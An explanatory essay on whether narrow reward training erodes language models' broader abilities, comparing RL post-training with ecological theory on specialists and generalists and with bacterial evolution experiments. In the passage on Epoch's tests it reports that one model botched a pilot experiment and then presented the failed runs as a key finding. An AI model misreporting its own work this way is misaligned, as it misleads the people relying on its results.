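# Narrow reward training and general world understanding in AI systems

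## The question, and how reward training works

A large language model is an AI system that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and outputs one of the likely ones. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. RL that comes after pretraining is called RL post-training. Mathematics and programming tasks make up a large part of it, because a computer can easily check the answers.

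Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, but a developer may then compute the reward on a single task, domain or training environment (the tasks, rules and scoring in which the model learns). The question is how such a narrow objective affects the model's other abilities. If only success at competition programming is rewarded, training might remove what the model had learned about medicine or tax law. That knowledge might instead decay slowly because nothing in the training maintains it. Or the practice might help elsewhere, for instance if a habit of checking each step carries over to work on contracts. Researchers call a drop in an earlier ability forgetting and a gain on untrained tasks transfer, and one model can show both. Ecologists have long asked a similar question about species in unchanging habitats, and their theory supplies predictions that experiments on AI can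 test.

### Two statements of the worry

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of this question in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests and then failed at simple things. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the next fix brings back the first. This can repeat several times.

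Sutskever had two explanations. The one he called "more whimsical" was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", although he added that it makes them more aware in some other ways. The other was that the developers are at fault. They didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they used all of it, but they do have to choose what to train on in RL, and companies have teams that keep producing new training environments. Sutskever suspected that these teams take inspiration from benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies want new models to score well. If the models also generalise poorly, their scores will overstate their usefulness. Patel replied that, on this account, the human researchers are the ones doing the real "reward hacking".

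These explanations differ on whether the same model handled the bug better before RL. If RL itself narrows a model, the earlier version should have done better. If developers merely picked training tasks that resemble the tests, the earlier version would have been no better with the bug, and RL would have raised the benchmark score without improving or weakening the model's other abilities.

The analogy Sutskever then offered fits the second explanation better than the first. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, only more so. But the first student does not forget anything. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever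 answered that such people have "it", something they had before they began practising. So the analogy illustrates weak generalisation and gives little reason to think that practice makes anyone narrower.

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, raises a similar worry in *The space of minds*, which compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to handle many tasks at once, some set by rivals and predators, and "failing at any task means death". That pushed them towards general intelligence. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text, some from RL on particular sets of problems, and some from tests of which version users prefer. None of this penalizes every gap in ability, so Karpathy argues that the model's abilities end up "jagged". His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which earlier models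 were known for getting wrong.

This claim is too strong as biology, since animals fail at things every day and live, and some species survive on a single food plant. A weaker version is more defensible. An animal that lacks a basic competence, whichever it is, will tend to leave fewer offspring, while a model that lacks one may lose nothing in training. This missing pressure could explain why some abilities fade or never form, but it does not show that RL destroys what pretraining built. Karpathy's remark that most of the signal comes from text gives some reason to doubt that it does.

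### From pretraining to reward

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. The training procedure then shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this over trillions of tokens, data that Sutskever described as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Chess notation, gossip and chemistry all contribute, since better prediction of any of them lowers the total error.

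The result is a policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible answer to a question some probability, however small. Later training changes these probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers collect these from people or from another model, then run the same calculation on them as in pretraining. This raises the probability of each example answer, even if the model would never have produced it.

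In RL post-training, the model has no example to copy. It produces its own answers, and training adjusts the policy according to their scores. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the current model produced. These outputs stay close to what the model already does, and an answer with a negligible probability will almost never come up, so no reward can reinforce it. In Sutskever's description of the basic method, a model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the solution's score is then used as the training signal for every step, useful or not.

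A common method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For example, a model might answer one mathematics problem eight times, with two correct answers that earn a reward of 1 and six incorrect answers that earn 0. The group average is 0.25, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. The original form of GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.433.

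| Answers | Reward | Minus the average | Divided by 0.433 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | up |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | down |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable. Each correct answer gets a push three times as strong as each wrong one. A cap stops the update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. The model learns from problems that it solves some of the time. If all eight answers had been correct, the average reward would have been 1, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. It would also have learned nothing if all eight had been wrong.

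This calculation does not include medicine or tax law. But the weights that produce the model's answers in algebra also produce its answers about medicine, so an update meant to improve algebra can change the medical answers too. We can't tell from the arithmetic of the update whether such side effects will be good or bad.

Many developers add a term that holds the policy near its starting point. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

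$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and after RL it uses algebra 99% of the time. With the new policy as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, the divergence is 0.64, and with the order reversed it is 1.61. If geometry disappears completely, the first value rises only to 0.69, while the second becomes infinite.

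The usual penalty in RL is a KL divergence with the new policy as its first argument. The penalty for dropping a method completely is therefore limited, and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. Some developers leave the penalty out, and those who use it compute it on the training problems, so it restrains the model's behaviour on other subjects only indirectly.

### Three kinds of loss

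When people say that reward training has made a model narrow, they may mean that its scores on other tasks have fallen, that it produces a smaller range of solutions, or that its world model has got worse. A world model is information inside a system that it can use to predict what happens next in its surroundings, such as where a ball will land or what a program will print. Any one of these changes can happen without the others, so an experiment that measures only one gives little evidence about the rest.

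Scores on other tasks are the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because they reflect a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. For example, after long training on math problems, a model may end every reply with just a number in a box, and it may fail to translate a letter for that reason alone. If it can translate the letter when the request is worded differently, it had not lost its knowledge of the language.

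The range of solutions a model produces can shrink while its average score stays the same. Suppose that before RL a model solves each of two problems in half of its attempts, and that afterwards it always solves one and never the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score is 50% both before and after RL. With eight attempts, the original model has a 99.6% chance of solving each problem, while the retrained model still solves only one. This can happen without the model getting worse at any other subject.

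A world model can also get worse while the system's score stays perfect. Consider an agent, a system that acts step by step, that is rewarded only for reaching the exit of one fixed maze. It may begin with something like a map and end with little more than a memorised list of turns. This loss will not affect its score until somebody blocks a corridor. Alternatively, the reward might lead the agent to build a better map and then take the same best route every time, so that its range of solutions shrinks as its world model improves.

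The separation is not complete, because a model that could no longer predict anything about the physical world would eventually do badly on tasks that require such predictions. But we could infer the loss from the model's performance only if the tests included those tasks.

### What comparisons of finished models leave open

The strongest commercial models seem like the natural place to check for narrowing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied. In November 2026, the group tested both on the kind of work its staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

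Each score is the percentage of items a model met on the checklist Epoch would use to judge a person's work, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the test's first round. That round used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment. One of the failures is close to what Sutskever had in mind. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

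These results don't establish that OpenAI's model had the narrower training, although Hong and colleagues do list training to the benchmark among the reasons why test scores mislead. In their October round, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier Fable 5.1 had shared the lead at 65% each. Models with nearly equal scores on an index can also have different abilities. The same two models were within two points of each other overall, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model at a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index and three points behind Anthropic's on software engineering. Rankings also depend on which tasks are tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark built by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip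 design, law and biology, even though they judged the model bad at software engineering.

The bigger problem is that neither company has published its training recipe. The two models may differ in size, pretraining text, amount of RL and training environments, and any of these differences could produce a gap of 17 points. It isn't even clear whether reward training helped or hurt. Fable 5.2 may have done better because it had less narrow reward training, or because Anthropic gave it more reward training on this kind of office work. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to test the same model before and after RL, with nothing else changed.

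## When ecology predicts specialists and when generalists

Few species can live in a wide range of conditions. The biologist Vaughn Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, contrasts the brown rat, which can, with an orchid that grows on trees in a cloud forest and may die out after a slight change in climate. The rarity of generalists is puzzling because almost every natural environment varies, and an organism that could cope with all of the variation would have more food and more places to live. The ecologist Richard Levins (1968), in *Evolution in Changing Environments*, asked why such generalists had not replaced the specialists. He assumed that being a generalist must have some disadvantage, and he built a model of when the benefits outweigh it.

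### Fitness in two habitats

Suppose an organism can live in two habitats, one wet and one dry. Its fitness in each is the number of offspring it leaves there, scaled so that the best type scores 1. Every possible type of organism is then a point on a graph, with fitness in the wet habitat on one axis and fitness in the dry habitat on the other. Levins called these points together the fitness set. Donaldson Matasci (2008) explains in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* that the downward-sloping part of the set's edge represents the trade-off, because any gain in one habitat along it brings a loss in the other.

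Suppose a wet specialist has a fitness of 1.0 in the wet habitat and 0.2 in the dry one, and a dry specialist has the reverse. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.60 in both habitats. If the best generalist scores above 0.60 in both, the edge of the fitness set bulges outwards and the trade-off is weak. If it scores below 0.60, the edge bends inwards and the trade-off is strong. In this example, the best generalist scores 0.55 in both, so the trade-off is only just strong.

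Whether 0.55 is good enough depends on the grain of the environment. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets all the conditions within its lifetime, while in a coarse-grained one, each individual lives under one set of conditions and its offspring live under another. These definitions come from *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020), a review of the theory and its tests.

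When the grain is fine, each individual spends half its life in each habitat, and fitness adds across the two halves. The wet specialist's total is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, which is higher than the generalist's 0.55. The generalist does better if the whole population spends one generation in the wet habitat and the next in the dry one. Fitness then multiplies, because the offspring of the wet generation are the parents of the dry one. Over the two generations, the wet specialist gets 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 and the generalist gets 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. This is equivalent to 0.45 per generation for the specialist and 0.55 for the generalist, and after ten generations the generalist has almost eight times as many descendants.

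In general, if an organism has fitness $w_1$ in a habitat that takes up a share $p$ of the time, and $w_2$ in the other, fine grain gives the arithmetic mean and coarse variation in time gives the geometric mean:

$$\text{arithmetic}=p\,w_1+(1-p)\,w_2 \qquad\qquad \text{geometric}=w_1^{\,p}\;w_2^{\,1-p}$$

A single very low value reduces a product much more than it reduces a sum, which is why the dry generations hurt the wet specialist so badly. But grain changes the winner only when the generalist is neither very good nor very bad:

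| Generalist's fitness in both habitats | Winner in fine grain (specialist gets 0.60) | Winner when generations alternate (specialist gets 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | generalist | generalist |
| 0.55 | specialist | generalist |
| 0.40 | specialist | specialist |

The two habitats may also differ in how often they occur. If a share $p$ of the generations is dry, the wet specialist's geometric mean is $0.2^{\,p}$, which equals the generalist's 0.55 when $p=\ln 0.55/\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. With 30% dry generations the wet specialist still wins, by 0.62 to 0.55, and the generalist wins only if the rarer habitat occurs more than about 37% of the time. In fine grain this generalist never wins, because the specialist in the more common habitat averages at least 0.60. An environment can therefore vary a good deal and still favour a specialist.

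Coarse variation in space works differently from coarse variation in time. If the wind scatters seeds so that half of each generation lands in wet soil and half in dry, each plant meets only one habitat, but the population meets the same mixture every year. Its growth follows the arithmetic mean, and the specialist wins. So the geometric mean applies when bad conditions hit the whole population at once. It can also apply within one lifetime. An insect that has to survive a hot summer and then a frost before it breeds leaves no offspring if it survives only one of them. Karpathy's picture of animals, in which failure at any task means death, is another example.

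A family can also beat the generalist if each parent produces half wet types and half dry types, whatever the weather. Its offspring average 0.60 in both wet and dry generations, so the family does better than the generalist even when the generations alternate. Biologists call this bet-hedging. It depends on every parent producing both types. Two separate families of specialists that breed true would each shrink to 0.20 of their size over a wet and a dry generation, against 0.30 for the generalist. This may explain why accounts of the theory differ. Visher and Boots summarise Levins as predicting a single specialist in fine grain and several specialists in coarse grain, whereas the generalist wins in alternating generations when only single types are compared.

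The types considered so far behave the same way everywhere, but many organisms adjust to their surroundings. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, makes the enzymes that digest lactose mainly when lactose is present. This is phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one organism to respond differently to different cues, and it can make the trade-off much less important. An organism that always recognised its habitat and behaved like the right specialist would score 1.0 in both habitats. If it were right 90% of the time, and different individuals made their mistakes independently, it would average 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If it were right only half the time, it would average 0.60, the same as bet-hedging. Plasticity also takes resources, since the organism must build and run whatever detects the cue. It needs a habitat that varies, because otherwise some responses are never triggered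 and become unused abilities like any other.

### How an unused ability disappears

We can use the fitness set to predict which type wins, but not to explain how a population in a constant habitat loses an ability. This loss can happen in two main ways.

One cause of specialization is a genetic trade-off. The same mutation may improve growth in the present habitat and harm it elsewhere, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy (pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits). Natural selection spreads the mutation because it helps in the present habitat, even though it reduces growth in others.

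The other is mutation accumulation, in which a mutation breaks an ability that the population no longer uses. This does no harm in the present habitat, so selection doesn't remove the mutation (relaxed selection), and it may spread by chance. The mutations that damage unused abilities are then different from those that improve the population. In bacteria, which copy their whole genome at each division, a harmless or slightly harmful mutation may also spread because it is in the same cell as a very useful one.

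Blind cavefish could be an example of either process. Eyes may have been a liability in the dark, where they can get injured or infected, or they may have decayed because sight no longer mattered. We can't rerun the fish's evolution, but biologists can look for signs of each process in laboratory populations. Losses from antagonistic pleiotropy should come early, when the population is adapting fastest, and should often affect the same abilities in separate populations. Losses from mutation accumulation should be slow, steady and scattered, and worse in populations that mutate more often.

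The steady pace follows from a short calculation. In a population of $N$ bacteria that each acquire $u$ harmless mutations per generation, $Nu$ new ones appear. Each has a chance of $1/N$ of eventually spreading to the whole population, so the number that do so is

$$Nu\times\frac{1}{N}=u$$

per generation, whatever the size of the population.

### Bacteria on one sugar

Biologists can freeze ancestral bacteria and revive them years later, which allows the before-and-after comparison that is missing for commercial AI models. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one strain, in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day his laboratory moved a hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask, which allowed six or seven generations a day. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

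Cooper and Lenski (2000) tested how the bacteria's ability to use other foods had changed, in a study included in Cooper's dissertation, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000). They took three clones from each population after 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations and tested them on plates with 95 carbon sources and a dye that registers respiration. Of the 64 sources that gave useful results, nine showed a consistent decline across the populations after 2,000 generations, and 16 did after both 10,000 and 20,000. Most of the losses therefore came early, while the bacteria were adapting fastest, and separate populations lost the same abilities, which suggests antagonistic pleiotropy.

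Three of the populations provided a further test because they had evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Cooper estimated that an ordinary population would acquire about 25 harmless mutations in its first 10,000 generations. The plates could detect perhaps one to five of these, and only about a third of those would have any effect, leaving roughly one visible loss per population. For the three mutator populations, the same reasoning gave about 76, 70 and 15, depending on when each became a mutator. Yet even after 20,000 generations, their diets were not significantly narrower than the others'.

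The loss of the ability to use ribose, a sugar, gave more direct evidence. All 12 populations lost it within 2,000 generations. Mutants that carried only the deletion that caused the loss had a small advantage on glucose, so selection favoured the loss. But the deletion also occurs unusually often, which helped it appear in every population.

Leiby and Marx (2014) re-examined the bacteria 14 years later in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* and came to a different conclusion. They first repeated the dye test and found much the same losses. But they also found a reason to distrust the test, because by this test the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, the one substrate on which they were known to have improved. The test also missed one population's evolved ability to live on citrate.

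Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates directly, in well-shaken cultures like Lenski's. They mainly used substrates on which the dye test had shown consistent losses, which should have made losses easier to find. In the counts below, each case is one evolved strain on one substrate, compared with the ancestor. The figures for ordinary strains at 20,000 generations and for mutators at 50,000 are calculated by subtraction from the totals they report.

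| Generations | Strains | Grew faster | Grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ordinary | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | mutator | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | ordinary | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | mutator | 39 | 115 |

More populations had become mutators by the later date, so the rows do not follow the same strains throughout, but the difference is still large. After 50,000 generations on a single sugar, the ordinary strains had gained more often than they had lost, and over two-thirds of all losses were in mutators, as mutation accumulation predicts. A temperature test also supports this explanation. Damaged proteins are often more stable at lower temperatures, and when Leiby and Marx cooled the cultures from 37°C to 30°C, growth returned in 35 of the 61 cases in which a mutator had stopped growing on a substrate, compared with 6 of 23 in the ordinary strains.

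Two observations complicate the idea that these bacteria lived in a constant habitat and lost what they did not need. First, they excrete acetate as they grow, which made the flask more varied than its recipe, and by 20,000 generations their strongest and most general improvement on any substrate other than glucose was on acetate. Second, Leiby and Marx compared the chemical reactions needed for each substrate with those needed for glucose, and found no relation between similarity and gain or loss. This does not fit the principle that similar tasks are less likely to interfere with one another, which *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* takes as its starting point.

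The new measurements did not rule out antagonistic pleiotropy. Leiby and Marx accept the ribose result and note that trade-offs could go undetected if different populations adapted through different mutations. The evidence on temperature also still holds, because it comes from measurements of growth rate, which the fault in the dye test does not affect. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that the same populations had become worse at growing in extreme heat and cold, and that mutators had declined no more than the rest. In his 2014 commentary, Cooper concluded that both processes had shaped the bacteria and that the decay had taken 25 years to detect.

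A constant habitat can even widen the range of conditions in which bacteria do well. Kurokawa, Nishimura and Ying (2022), in *Experimental Evolution Expands the Breadth of Adaptation to an Environmental Gradient*, evolved five strains of *E. coli* in one medium and tested them in 29 mixtures of its eight chemical components. The strains had improved across these mixtures as well as in the original medium. However, the mixtures all resembled the original medium, so they were a much milder test than a new food would be.

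### Habitats that alternate

If Levins's model is right, populations that alternate between two habitats should become broader than those that stay in one. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* (Fasanello, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 448 yeast lineages evolved for 50 days, or about 500 generations, in media with salt or copper. Some lived at a constant concentration, and others switched between two concentrations every day, or about every ten generations. The team then drew a straight line between the average scores of the lineages from constant clean medium and those from constant high stress, which corresponds to the line between the two specialists in the model. A lineage below this line had given up some performance to become broader.

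Of the 105 fluctuating lineages in the salt experiment, 58 fell below the line, 30 were on it within the limits of measurement, and 17 were above it. Of the 88 in the copper experiment, 46 were below the line, 34 were on it, and 8 were above it. Most of the lineages that lived with change had therefore given up some performance, but a substantial minority had not. Measurement error may have put some lineages above the line, since those are the best of nearly 200.

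The copper results also show that breadth can be a disadvantage even without a trade-off. Yeast that evolved in constant high copper did no worse than its ancestor in clean medium, yet the fluctuating lineages still fell below the line on average. They may have adapted more slowly. A mutation that helps only in copper spreads only on copper days, so a population that divides its time takes longer to acquire it. Given enough time, it might catch up.

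An experiment on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest, found both a benefit and a cost to breadth. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, kept ten lines on wheat, ten on barley and ten that switched between the two every three generations. After 45 generations, the alternating lines did better on barley than their ancestor and no worse on wheat. They also did better on plants that none of the lines had met during the experiment. They ended a two-week test on brome, a wild grass, with more than twice as many mites as the barley lines and about 24 times as many as the wheat lines. On wheat, however, they ended with only a little over half as many as the wheat lines. On barley, they matched the barley lines at generation 45 but had only about three-quarters as many mites at generation 60.

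The specialists' losses were less clear. The barley lines did as well on wheat as the alternating lines, but the wheat lines did worse than the alternating lines on barley, which Skoracka and colleagues describe as a cost of specialisation. *Hunger Artists*, a study of yeast adapted to scarce sugar, uses a stricter standard and counts a trade-off only when a line falls below its ancestor. By the mite study's own estimates, the wheat lines at generation 45 were somewhat above their ancestor on barley, so they had improved less than the other lines but had not lost any of their original ability.

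In another experiment, adapting to two pollutants had no greater drawbacks than adapting to one. In *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017) raised nematode worms for 22 generations in uranium, in salt, or in the two by turns, with six populations of 500 worms in each treatment. At generation 18, the alternating worms did as well as or better than the specialists in both pollutants, although the researchers had expected them to lose more by adapting. Every population that had adapted to pollution did worse than the controls in clean conditions, but alternation did not make this loss larger. Worms adapted to salt did worse in uranium than those adapted to uranium, while worms adapted to uranium did as well in salt as the salt worms.

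The order of the changes may matter as well as their frequency. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, moved 24 populations of *E. coli* between 15°C and 43°C, either in a regular pattern or at random. They counted a clone as a generalist if it grew faster than its ancestor at both temperatures. Generalists were more common under regular change, but with so few populations the evidence is borderline (p = 0.054). The pattern had no significant effect on the number of specialists. The regular populations also had to grow by a set amount before each switch, so regularity itself may not explain the difference.

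Two clones from the slower regular pattern behaved as if they had come to rely on the sequence. They grew at 15°C at least as well as their ancestor after a spell at 43°C, but worse than it after a spell at 15°C. Heat had become a cue for cold, a form of plasticity that would be a handicap wherever cold did not follow heat.

### Where biologists still disagree

Levins's model is best at predicting the direction of change. In the yeast and the mites, variable conditions tended to produce organisms that did well in a wider range of conditions, and stable ones produced organisms that did particularly well in the conditions they evolved in. This pattern does not always hold. Skoracka and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that supported the prediction, but judge that most studies have given no clear evidence for it. The four alternating experiments above gave both conditions roughly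 equal time, so none of them tests whether a habitat can be too rare to matter.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, explained that models of this kind give up precision and predict inequalities rather than exact numbers. The threshold of 37% depends entirely on the fitness values in the example. If each specialist scored 0.4 in the other habitat instead of 0.2, the better specialist would beat the generalist at any division of time. The shape of the trade-off matters just as much, as Kisdi (2001) found in a related two-habitat model, and biologists seldom know that shape in advance. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, extended the approach to two habitats, one of which gradually changes.

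The main disagreement is about how common trade-offs are. Levins assumed them in his model and did not specify their cause. Visher and Boots report that biologists comparing the fitness of viruses on different hosts find negative correlations, positive correlations and no correlation. A positive correlation means that the viruses that do well on one host also tend to do well on the other.

Biologists who think that trade-offs are widespread can reasonably reply that many experiments find none because they start with poorly adapted organisms and stop too soon. An organism well inside the fitness set can improve in both habitats at once, and it has to give something up only when it reaches the edge. Visher and Boots cite an experiment in which *E. coli* adapting to several foods at first kept up with specialists and later fell behind. The mites' disadvantage on barley also appeared late. A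 2017 meta-analysis by Bono and colleagues found trade-offs more often in longer experiments and when populations had evolved in uniform conditions.

But this reply makes the claim hard to refute, because any experiment without a trade-off might have been too short. A late loss is also weak evidence for a trade-off, since harmful mutations have had more time to accumulate. Lenski's populations are the longest test available. Their adaptation to glucose had slowed greatly by 20,000 generations, as we would expect near an edge, yet at 50,000 generations the ordinary strains still showed more gains than losses on other foods.

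## Reward training as a form of selection, and what it predicts

Biologists often describe natural selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. In a simplified setting, reward training follows the same equation exactly, with the possible answers to one prompt as the types and their reward as fitness. But the equation does not cover forgetting, which affects prompts outside the training task and depends on how a network shares its weights between tasks.

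### Selection among the answers to one prompt

Suppose a model has one prompt to answer and keeps an adjustable score $y(a)$ for each possible answer $a$. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{y(b)}}$$

Let $r(a)$ be the reward for answer $a$, and $\bar r=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$ the average reward. Training moves the scores in whichever direction raises $\bar r$ fastest for a step of a given size. The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the scores move, and the natural gradient measures it by how far the probabilities move, in terms of KL divergence. With a table of scores like this one, the natural gradient simply raises each score at a rate equal to its reward, so $dy(a)/dt=r(a)$, where $t$ is the amount of training. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the result is

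$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\,[\,r(a)-\bar r\,]$$

This is the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the derivation, and Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, had earlier built a training method for game-playing agents on the same relation. The solution is

$$\pi_t(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{\,t\,r(a)}$$

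Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the same odds relative to each other, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays there. The average reward rises at a rate equal to its variance:

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt}=\sum_a r(a)\,\pi(a)\,[\,r(a)-\bar r\,]=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the reward of a model that is right with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time, and zero for one that is always right or always wrong. GRPO likewise learns nothing from problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Biologists call the rule Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) derives a version for separate generations, in which the gain is the variance divided by the average fitness.

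Common training methods use the ordinary gradient, which changes the scores at a rate of $\pi(a)[r(a)-\bar r]$. The extra factor $\pi(a)$ makes rare answers slow to recover. Hennes and colleagues showed this in a coin-matching game against an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the ordinary gradient had made tails so improbable that the learner took a long time to return to it.

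The extra factor also gives common answers an advantage over rare ones that are equally good, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved. For example, suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both gradients can bring the errors down to 1%, but they leave different mixtures of methods:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
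| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| After training by the natural gradient | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| After training by the ordinary gradient | 95% | 4% | 1% |

With more training by the ordinary gradient, geometry would shrink towards zero. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a mathematical model of GRPO, where the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually displaces the others.

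*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identifies a practical disadvantage of the natural gradient. An answer with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 samples, so a replicator-style method must give it 100 times the weight when it does, which makes the updates noisier. In the ordinary gradient, the factor $\pi(a)$ cancels this weight.

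### How training on one task changes another

If a model kept a separate row of scores for every prompt, training on algebra would never change its answers about medicine. But a network uses the same weights for both. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the average reward on task A, which lists how much that reward would change for a small increase in each weight. A training step on A with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta\,g_A$, and to first order it changes the average reward on task B, $J_B$, by

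$$\Delta J_B\approx \eta\; g_A\cdot g_B$$

The inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Here is an example with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Task | Gradient | Inner product with algebra | Change in reward after a step on algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.05 |
| Tax law | (1, 1) | 3 | +0.03 |
| Translation | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
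| Medicine | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.01 |

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses the sign of this product to define transfer and interference between two examples. A negative product is the counterpart of a genetic trade-off, since the same change improves one task and harms the other. But it indicates a trade-off only at the model's current weights, and other weights might do better on both tasks.

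The inner product is the same in either order, so a step on medicine would harm algebra exactly as much as a step on algebra harms medicine. In animals, losses can be one-sided, as with the nematodes in uranium and salt. In a network, a one-sided loss would have to come from differences in the size or number of steps, or from effects that the first-order formula leaves out.

One such effect matters when the model is already as good at task B as it can be. Then $g_B$ is zero, and so is the first-order change. But almost any small change to the weights now lowers performance on B, and the loss grows with the square of the distance moved. Each update uses only a sample of prompts and answers, so the gradient contains random errors that move the weights in no particular direction, the counterpart of genetic drift. These random steps partly cancel, so the squared distance grows in proportion to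 the number of steps, and the loss should be slow and steady, as in mutation accumulation. However, while bacteria keep mutating however well adapted they are, GRPO's updates vanish once every answer to a prompt earns the same reward. Drift should therefore fade as the model masters the task it is trained on, unless the developer also uses a method such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step.

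*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) proves that first-order forgetting disappears when two tasks use entirely separate weights. But Riemer and colleagues point out that this separation would also prevent transfer, because practice at one task can help another only through weights they share.

The formula works well in a very simple system. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a trainable electrical network that learned one task and then another. When the two tasks were identical, their gradients pointed the same way and the network forgot nothing. When the second task required opposite outputs for the same inputs, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. A second task halfway between the identical and reversed ones caused much less forgetting than the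 reversed one.

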